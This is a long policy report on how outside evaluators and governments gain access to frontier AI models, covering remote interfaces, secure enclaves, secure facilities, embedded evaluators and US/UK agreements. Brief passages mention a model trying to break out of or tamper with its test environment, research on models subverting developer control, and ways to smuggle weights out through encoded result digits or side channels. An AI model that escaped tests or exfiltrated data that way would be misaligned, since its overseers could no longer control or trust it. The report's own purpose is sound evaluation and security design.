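Casper and colleagues note that an audit can expose poor performance, vulnerabilities or careless risk management, which could harm a developer's reputation and possibly make it legally liable. A developer can fairly object to a wrong finding and needs a chance to correct it, but the harm from an accurate finding is a poor reason to keep evaluators out, since the purpose of an audit is to find such problems. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditing that leaves no gap in liability for harm.

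The opposite danger is that developers have too much influence over what evaluators report. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can substantially influence the work's timing, scope and publication, so readers may not know whether a bad result was softened or withheld. Evaluators who depend on invitations may also soften a report without being asked, and the Hugging Face investigators acknowledged this kind of pressure.

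Financial auditing offers a partial answer, because US public companies must publish the auditor's report with their annual accounts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI developers should be able to correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. The public could get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version.

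A contract could turn these principles into specific rights:

- The developer has a fixed period, such as ten business days, to correct errors and identify trade secrets or dangerous details. After that, the evaluator may publish.
- An independent person settles disputes about redactions, and the developer can't remove a conclusion because it is unfavourable.
- The public report states what access the evaluator had, what the developer refused and what kind of information it removed.
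- The evaluator may give the full report to named regulators.
- The developer may not end the evaluation early because of what the evaluator has found.

These terms would protect a government evaluator only if they were consistent with its promise of confidentiality. After *Monsanto*, a US agency that promises to keep everything secret might have to pay compensation if it later publishes a trade secret to warn the public. The agreement should therefore state the exceptions to confidentiality before the developer hands anything over.

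The pesticide law that Congress passed in 1978 is a useful precedent. It allowed the release of health and safety data but protected manufacturing processes unless disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. An AI agreement could likewise allow the release of test results but protect training methods, with the same exception.

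## Remote access that keeps the weights with the developer

Contracts and laws can punish someone who leaks a model, but they can't undo the leak. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and having evaluators send their experiments there. If the interface is flexible enough, evaluators can run any process on a model without copying it, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

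### Sending experiments to the model

Researchers already work this way on open models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a programming tool called NNsight and a computing service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The service runs experiments on models too large for most laboratories, such as the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. One example experiment sets three activations in a smaller Llama model to a high value, so that it completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". An experiment like this takes four steps:

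1. The researcher writes Python code that reads or changes chosen activations, and marks the values to keep.
2. NNsight converts the code into a list of operations and the connections between them, called an intervention graph, and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF carries out those operations at the right points while the model processes the prompt.
4. NDIF sends back only the values the researcher marked.

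Many researchers can share one running model because the graph never permanently changes it. Anthropic's internal tool, Garçon, runs any code a researcher writes, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. A graph of known operations should also be easier for a developer to check than arbitrary code.

The same approach works on very large models. *vLLM-Lens* is a tool released through the UK government's GitHub account. It ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples on Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion weights, in less than four and a half minutes on four servers. In a separate test on a model with 30 billion weights, reading the activations slowed the model by about 20%.

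NDIF hosts only models with public weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe companies could offer the same service for closed models. But NNsight lets researchers keep any value they choose, so a company would first have to limit what leaves its servers.

### Why only small results should leave

Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer produces 16,384 values per token, and each value takes two bytes. The activations for one token then take up

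100 × 16,384 × 2 = 3,276,800 bytes,

or about 3.3 megabytes. A million tokens produce about 3.3 terabytes. If the model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, the weights take up only one terabyte. An output limit loose enough to let out those activations would therefore also let out the whole model three times over.

The table shows how long different results would take to leave at ten kilobytes per second.

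| What leaves the server | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All activations for a million tokens | 3.3 TB | 10 years |
| All the weights | 1 TB | 3 years |
| One layer's activations for a million tokens | 33 GB | 38 days |
| One probe score per token for a million tokens | 2 MB | 3 minutes |
| The probe itself | 33 KB | 3 seconds |

Evaluators should therefore train and run their probes on the developer's servers and take away only the scores. They could also store the activations there to try other methods on them before the project ends.

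A speed limit alone isn't enough, because ten kilobytes per second adds up to 24 gigabytes over four weeks, or 2.4% of the weights. A total limit of 100 megabytes would allow 50 sets of probe scores like the one in the table but only 0.01% of the weights. Neither limit protects small secrets such as the model's width, so someone still has to check what the results contain.

### Writing tests on a mock model

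Evaluators need a way to write and debug their code before they send it. NNsight provides a version of the model that has the right layers but no weights, which lets researchers catch errors such as lists of the wrong length.

A developer can also supply a mock model, a fake with the same interface as the real one. The evaluator writes a test that runs on the mock and submits the code, along with rules for what it may use and what it may return. The developer reviews the code, runs it on the real model and releases the agreed results.

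A mock can show that the code runs but not that the test works. For example, an evaluator can't tell from a mock how strongly they can steer the real model before it starts to write nonsense. Finding the right strength might take five attempts, and if the developer needed two days to review each one, the reviews would take up half of a 20-day evaluation. The developer could avoid this by approving the code once and letting the evaluator change certain settings within a fixed range.

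### Why evaluators need privacy too

In both of these arrangements, the developer can see the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this makes the results harder to trust. They describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. The evaluator may need access to the model's internals, and the developer may need to watch the test to be sure the evaluator is following the rules.

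An evaluator may want to hide test questions, mainly because they could end up in the developer's training data and inflate later scores, and because questions about weapons or hacking may be dangerous in themselves. The evaluator may also want to hide the test method so that the developer can't game it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars used details such as speed and steering-wheel position to detect an official test and changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need to build a detector, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

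Some developers promise not to keep evaluators' queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators can verify this. The organisers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers.

Hiding a test's methods from the developer can also make the test worse. After an early outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information. That would only partly help, because evaluators may not know what to ask for. The case for secrecy is strongest when a government's questions are classified, and much weaker for a standard probe, where the developer's advice may improve the test more than secrecy does.

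One solution is a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the test, but both sides would have to trust it. Secure enclaves are meant to remove the need for one.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software the enclave has loaded. Anyone can compare this hash with the one they expect, a check called attestation.

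Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an evaluation runs:

1. One side starts the enclave, and both sides check its signed hash.
2. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test so that each can write compatible code.
3. Each side uploads its code and its secret material, the weights or the questions, through an encrypted connection.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
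5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed on, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this in two pilots.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | AISI and Anthropic | Google; the Singapore AI Safety Institute; the nonprofit AVERI; the benchmark organisation MLCommons |
| Model | GPT-2, an old open model with at most about 1.5 billion weights | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed commercial model |
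| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unused questions from MLCommons; private questions from the Singapore institute |
| Hidden from the evaluator | The weights, but not the architecture | The weights and some of the code |

The 2024 pilot used GPT-2 and the dataset in place of Anthropic's models and AISI's confidential questions, so it put no real secrets at risk. It showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this was spent transferring the material and running the test.

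Charnock and colleagues cite this pilot as evidence that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. At the pilot's pace, an evaluator who revised a test 100 times would need about 47 hours of joint calls. The steps described in 2026 let each side upload and approve material separately, which might make the calls unnecessary, but someone would have to pay for the enclave while it sat idle. The 2026 pilot still needed a lot of coordination, and Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

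The 2026 pilot protected real secrets. AVERI's staff encrypted their own questions and decrypted the answers themselves. But the pilot relied on Google more than an ideal test would, because the enclave ran on Google's cloud and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator who distrusted Google could ask to run the enclave on a neutral company's cloud, but the encrypted weights would then leave Google's servers.

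Neither pilot gave evaluators activations or gradients, but enclaves can support work that uses them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave computing, ran tools for reading a model's internals inside an enclave for Pour Demain, a Brussels-based organisation. Tinfoil found that the tools themselves slowed the model by a few percentage points at most.

### Proving a computation

With an enclave, both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A cryptographic proof can remove that need. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The evaluator sends the test questions, and the developer runs the model and returns the answers with a proof. If the answers came from other weights, the evaluator's software would almost certainly reject the proof.

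This can work because checking a calculation may take far less effort than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the evaluator can pick a random list of numbers r and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. For example, take

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (2 0; 1 2), claimed C = (4 4; 10 9),

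where a semicolon separates the rows. With r = (1, 1), the left side is (8, 18) and the right side is (8, 19), so the claim is false. The last number in C should be 8. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications and the check takes about 800 million.

This simple check requires the evaluator to see the matrices. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this, but the developer needs much more computation to produce one than to run the model.

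The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed for auditing with such proofs also let the developer see the whole test. The researchers knew of no work on proving that a developer had not recorded an evaluator's queries. That would be hard to prove, since a calculation can be correct even if someone also copied its input.

### What these methods cost

The usual estimate that an enclave on an H100 adds less than 5% to the computing cost comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip. Neither pilot measured this independently. Enclaves that use only ordinary processors are much more expensive. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) cost 21.7 times as much to run as the same model on a graphics chip without an enclave.

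No one seems to have published a measurement for a model of frontier size. The 2026 pilot used one H100, but a trillion weights at one byte each would fill at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the memory needed to run the model. Trask and colleagues describe encrypted clusters of many machines as the next step. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the technique needed significant efficiency improvements before frontier models could use it.

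Nobody seems to have published how much computing a proof at that scale takes, either. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the test, proving a one-hour test would take about six weeks on the same machines. That would be too slow for a full evaluation, though a developer might produce proofs for a small random sample of answers.

| Arrangement | Can the developer see the test? | Cost |
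|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Yes | About 20% slower when reading activations, in one test |
| Mock model | Yes | Mostly staff time |
| Secure enclave | No | Under 5% on one chip, according to NVIDIA; unknown for a frontier model |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes, in the proposals so far | Unknown for a frontier model |

### Is it the model people use?

A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and give customers a more useful but riskier one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about the model. This would prevent honest mistakes, but a dishonest developer could give two models the same identifier.

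A hash of the weights is harder to fake. An enclave could compute one when it loads the model and sign it together with the test results. But the hash identifies only the model inside the enclave. To show that customers get the same model, the developer could serve them from enclaves too, or let inspectors choose servers at random and hash the weights there.

Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and changing even one weight changes the hash. A mismatch may therefore mean that the developer compressed the model rather than swapped it, so evaluators would need to test the compressed version as well. Even when the hashes match, the model can behave differently with another system prompt or filter.

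Evaluators can also send the same prompts to the tested model and the public one and compare the answers. If the models answer 1% of prompts differently, 300 prompts would have about a 95% chance of revealing a difference. But random sampling can make a single model answer the same prompt in different ways, so evaluators would need token probabilities or many repeated answers. Brundage and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet understand the limits of such methods well enough.

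### Checking code and blocking side channels

In an enclave, each side has to make sure the other's code won't leak its secrets, even though some of that code may be secret too. The software in the 2026 pilot let each side hide parts of its code if those parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data over a network. Rewriting Gemini's code to meet this condition was too much work, so AVERI accepted some Google code that it couldn't inspect. AVERI therefore relied partly on trusting that code to keep its questions secret.

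A malicious evaluator could use even approved functions to hide data in ordinary results. For example, a program could report 1,000 accuracy scores and encode some of the weights in their last digits. Rounding the scores and limiting the total output would keep such a leak small. The developer's code could also hide the evaluator's test questions in the results. The evaluator can reduce that risk by making sure the developer doesn't receive the results.

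Information can also leak through side channels, which are by-products of a computation such as its timing. The time a model takes to process each encrypted question might reveal the question's length. In a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model's architecture, a problem that the 2024 pilot's organisers listed for future research. Padding every question to the same length and sending messages at fixed intervals would hide these patterns but waste computing power.

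Mistakes in the surrounding software are a more ordinary danger. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of a system that processes private messages in enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have been able to get around the system's privacy protections.

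Keeping a test secret from the developer also makes the test harder to supervise. The developer can't see whether an evaluator is using a helpful-only model to plan an attack, or whether the model is trying to break out of the test. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could stop a model that tampers with its test environment, but the checks they describe measure software as it loads and might miss later changes. An automated monitor inside the enclave could watch the run and stop it if necessary, provided both sides had approved the monitor's code and agreed on what it may report.

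## Secure facilities for work on full weights

Remote access suits experiments that take a few weeks and that the developer may supervise. Some projects last much longer, need far more computing power or use questions that can't legally leave a classified network. For these, evaluators can work inside the developer's offices, or the developer can install a copy of the model in a secure government building.

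### When remote access falls short

An interpretability team that spends two years working out how one model functions needs the same weights throughout, but developers retire models and change their software, so the interface the team depends on may not last that long. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't query the model behind most of the agents, but they could have tested it if a government facility had held a copy.

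Large fine-tuning runs compete with the developer's own work for chips. The developer can also see the fine-tuning data, which may be the most sensitive part of a weapons test.

A government has the best reason to move the model to a secure facility when the questions are classified. Rules on classified information require approved computers and cleared staff, so an evaluator can't send classified questions about nuclear weapon design to an ordinary company server, however good its encryption.

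An evaluator may also distrust the developer's servers. Testing a separate copy stops the developer from interfering during the test, but the evaluator would still have to check that customers get the same model.

### Three places to put the model

| | Developer's site | Government facility | Jointly controlled site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys to the encrypted weights | The developer | The government | Each side holds half |
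| Who can see the tests | Both, unless the tests run in an enclave | The government | Whoever the two sides agree on |
| Who supplies the computing power | The developer | The government | Either or both |
| What happens at the end | Evaluators return their devices and leave | The government deletes its copy, or keeps it for later tests | Both sides watch the deletion |

At the developer's site, evaluators can test the model, question engineers and read internal code. The weights don't move, but the developer can watch the work and end the visit.

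A government facility gives evaluators more privacy but less context, because the weights arrive without the training records or the people who made them. Running a frontier model also usually requires the developer's software, so cleared engineers from the company might have to install it, and could then leave before the tests begin.

A joint site prevents either side from starting the model alone. It also lets either side stop the work by withholding approval, so the agreement needs a way to settle disputes quickly. None of the real cases below uses such a site.

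### From arrival to deletion

Suppose a developer sends a trillion-weight model to a government laboratory. Staff could protect it in seven steps:

1. They put the computers on a network with no connection to the internet, and bring in test files on scanned drives or through a device that lets data travel only inwards.
2. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave and sends the key separately. The laboratory checks the files against the developer's hash.
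3. Two people must approve each use of the key.
4. Security officials screen everyone who can enter the room or manage the computers.
5. Reviewers inspect every result before it leaves.
6. The system records who entered, what they ran and what they took out, and sends the log to a machine that the laboratory's administrators can't alter.
7. At the end, both sides destroy the key and account for every drive.

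For the third step, a computer can split the key. It generates a random string of the same length, then writes 0 wherever the two strings match and 1 wherever they differ. If the key is 1011 and the random string is 0110, the result is 1101. One person keeps 0110 and the other keeps 1101. Comparing these two strings in the same way recovers 1011. Each half is useless alone because it could belong to any key.

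Splitting the key doesn't protect the weights once the model is running, because an administrator who controls the computer could copy the decrypted weights from its memory. The two-person rule therefore also has to cover software changes and entry to the room.

The developer and the government each need a reviewer to inspect results, the developer to protect its trade secrets and the government to protect its classified information. If the results are classified, the developer's reviewer needs a security clearance too.

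Destroying the encryption key makes the drives unreadable if they only ever held encrypted files. Fine-tuned versions need to be deleted in the same way. But no procedure can prove that nobody made another copy earlier, so confidence in the deletion depends on how well the other controls worked.

| Control | Attacker it mainly stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Remote hackers | A tampered drive or chip; an unnoticed connection |
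| Encrypted weights | A thief who takes a drive | Someone who controls the running computer |
| Two-person approval | One bribed insider | Two insiders working together |
| Screened staff | People with known foreign ties or debts | A spy with a clean record |
| Inspected results | An insider smuggling out weights | Ideas that someone memorises |
| Logs | An insider who fears discovery | An attacker who expects to be far away by then |
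| Verified deletion | A thief who arrives after the project | Copies made earlier |

A facility that did all this well might stop criminal groups and insiders (RAND's SL3), but stopping leading state hackers would take SL4 or SL5. Hurel and colleagues base their controls partly on "assume breach", the principle of designing a system as though an attacker were already inside. They assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

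### How much hardware a trillion weights need

The estimate below assumes servers with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. It also assumes that running the model takes two bytes per weight. Fine-tuning all the weights takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy and eight for the optimiser states. Both tasks need extra working memory, assumed here to be 25%.

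| | Running | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the model | 2 TB | 16 TB |
| With working memory | 2.5 TB | 20 TB |
| Chips, in whole servers | 24 | 144 |
| Operations per token | 2 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Tokens per second | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| Cost at $40,000 per chip | $1 million | $5.8 million |

If each chip manages 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, collecting activations for a billion tokens would take 2.4 days. Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, the amount of hazardous biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used, would take about nine hours. Reinforcement learning would take much longer because the model has to write many attempts, one token at a time.

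Evaluators could often use less hardware. Fine-tuning with LoRA needs little more memory than running the model. Many very large models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces computing time but not the memory needed.

The assumed price per chip includes a share of the server and network. At that price, the larger system would cost roughly 7% of AISI's annual budget. Building and guarding the room could easily cost more than the system.

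### Los Alamos: a copy for use

A US government laboratory already runs a frontier developer's closed model on its own machine. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes a joint deployment with Microsoft for researchers at Los Alamos and two other national laboratories. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

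By August the model o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced. People had brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked briefcases with armed security, according to Keating's (2026) Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes.

Venado has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips. If each has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, the smaller of the two sizes NVIDIA sells, running a trillion-weight model would take about 1% of the machine, and full fine-tuning would take about 8%. So the US government already owns enough hardware for serious work on full weights, although safety researchers would have to compete with weapons scientists for time on it.

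The agreement was mainly for using the model, not studying it. Los Alamos lists applications such as research on how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". The second comes closest to AI safety, but the announcement doesn't explain what the work involves or mention permission to inspect the model's internals or retrain it. In an earlier, separate project, the laboratory had worked with OpenAI on safety and on assessing o1's reasoning. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Keating he couldn't remember discussing the probability of an AI catastrophe with colleagues.

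Even so, Venado weakens the objection that a developer can never safely put its weights in a government building, since OpenAI accepted that risk to let the government use its model. A safety evaluator could ask to work on weights under the same protection, though few evaluators have the guards and secure networks of a nuclear weapons laboratory.

The installation took about seven months from the agreement. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time Los Alamos announced the installation, so a safety test on the same schedule would have come too late to affect o3's release. Later installations should be quicker if the building, network and contracts are already in place, since copying two terabytes at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes.

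### Classified testing without a known copy

CAISI's agreements are for safety and security testing. Those it signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, and developers also supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards. By May 2026, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

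The Decoder's report doesn't mention weights. In a classified test, people on a classified network must be able to reach the model, but the government doesn't have to hold it. Some cloud companies run data centres approved for classified work, where a developer could install the model and keep control of it. This arrangement would hide CAISI's questions from most of the developer's staff, but it wouldn't let CAISI read the model's activations or fine-tune it.

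### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study its system for monitoring agents, as Reuters reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building. They could read internal code and found several new vulnerabilities. A copy of the weights would have helped them little, because the flaws were in the system around the model.

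Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' October article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture would seriously restrict work on full weights, because researchers can't work out what the weights do without knowing how the layers connect.

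OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November. Their terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will study | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints and training data | OpenAI can withhold material for security, technical or commercial reasons |
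| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, episode logs and monitoring records | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a few models, raw chains of thought and many transcripts | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training problems, using models' internals | OpenAI calls it "deep access" | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

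Apollo's project covers questions that nobody could answer from finished weights alone, such as whether training rewarded subversion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Apollo can publish relevant information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes these terms, adds that Apollo may disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm information.

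Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-level". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the published terms don't mention sending them to a government.

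Critics consider these arrangements much narrower than the September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen access, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved. Access to Slack messages may matter little for comparing checkpoints, but it matters more for finding problems nobody has thought to ask about, since an engineer's passing complaint could be the first clue.

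Money can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic will pay its first named embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI is giving Transluce computing power, equipment and workspace, but no money. Government evaluators would avoid the commercial conflict, although a government that buys a company's models has its own interests.

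All these projects give access for safety research, and some go well beyond queries. But the evaluators are private organisations working on company equipment, and none of the reported terms lets them take away a copy of the weights.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear inspection is an obvious comparison for the secure research environments that Casper and colleagues propose. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear sites to check that countries haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons. They count and weigh the material, seal containers and install cameras. AI developers want protections similar to those countries have during these inspections. Countries can reject individual inspectors and, in some inspections, cover equipment to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still complete their checks.

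The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount that might be enough for one bomb, so inspectors can design their checks to detect a loss of that size. But counting drives wouldn't reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Evaluators also have no agreed measurement that shows a model is safe.

The inspectors' legal position is different too. Countries accept IAEA inspections under international agreements, while the embedded evaluators depend on a company's consent.

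The comparison with nuclear inspections supports visits to the developer more than it supports government-held weights. IAEA inspectors take small samples for analysis and leave the rest of the nuclear material where it is. The AI equivalent would be to run tests on the developer's machines and take away only results that have been inspected.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic prefers to compare METR to bank supervisors, who station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. This comparison is closer because bank inspectors also judge how a company manages its risks, although METR lacks their legal powers.

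### When a copy is worth the risk

For most safety questions, a government would learn more by sending its own staff to the developer than by holding the weights. On-site staff can combine tests of the model with training records and interviews, without creating another copy of the weights for thieves to target. The developer keeps some control over what the staff see, so the staff need the right to report when it refuses them access.

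A government copy of the weights is easier to justify for classified tests and for cases where evaluators have good reason to think the developer is interfering. Having a copy makes evaluators only partly independent, since the developer still chooses which weights to send. The laboratory should be at least as secure as the developer and keep the copy only until the project ends.

For long interpretability projects, a government could reduce the danger from theft by taking its copy of the weights a year after release. A stolen model becomes less valuable as competitors catch up, but researchers could still learn a lot from it about how such models work. Tests meant to inform a release decision must be run before release, when a thief would gain most from stealing the weights.

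## What governments have been given and what they can require

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work for private organisations. Government evaluators in the United States and the United Kingdom also depend on developers' consent. The European Union can compel access to a model, but it could not fine a developer for refusing until August 2026.

### Agreements in the United States

The US government signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by the standards agency NIST, describes how the agreements would give CAISI access to each company's major new models before and after public release. CAISI, which is part of NIST, was then called the US AI Safety Institute. The government and the companies also planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

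In May 2026 CAISI extended this testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, so a developer that lets CAISI test a model may also be giving other agencies access to it. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated terms.

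These announcements show that CAISI can query models before release, often in versions with weaker safeguards. NIST has not announced whether CAISI can also fine-tune the models, read their activations or inspect their training data. CAISI might have such access confidentially. The 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

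The public now learns even less about the tests. CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to a November 2026 AP report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told AP that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that this could politicise the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

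The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. At the prices assumed earlier, the chips needed to fine-tune all the weights of a trillion-weight model would cost more than half of the $10 million. Deeper access would therefore be of limited use to the centre unless it got more money or developers supplied the computing power.

### Previews of covered models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Public release could come later.

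The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order prohibits using these provisions to require a licence or approval for new models, so a developer can decline to take part.

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The companies at a White House meeting that month agreed to it, as Fortune (2026) reported. What the public knows about the contents comes mostly from unnamed sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework

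- covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either
- requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model during the review
- involves officials from several agencies.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the product that customers will use, but it rules out comparing early checkpoints unless the developer supplies them separately.

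Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September, citing sources, that it was still unclear who could access or review the models and what counted as covered. Companies at the August meeting couldn't photograph or scan the framework, so they were essentially relying on memory.

The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's power both to set the standard for covered models and to decide which models meet it. It proposes having federally funded research centres assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money.

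The order does not mention weights, activations or training data. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of their own attack tests. The answers would give officials more information but would not let them search the training data themselves.

The US government has been more forceful about who may not use a model. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it was so hard to block only foreign nationals. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary on the episode, warns that a government can also command what companies now offer voluntarily. The directive shows that companies have reason to stay on good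 terms with Washington, but it does not prove that officials can demand internals, because it restricted access to the models and did not make Anthropic open them to inspectors.

### How AISI lost and regained access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a British government department and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Some developers have given it more than ordinary query access. In 2025, for example, OpenAI supplied models without guardrails. AISI has announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Neither the agreements nor the memorandum gives Britain a legal right to access future models.

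AISI's access became uncertain in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, the first time it had left AISI out of pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

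On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI's early test of Astra could still be consistent with that policy, since US officials may have finished their review first.

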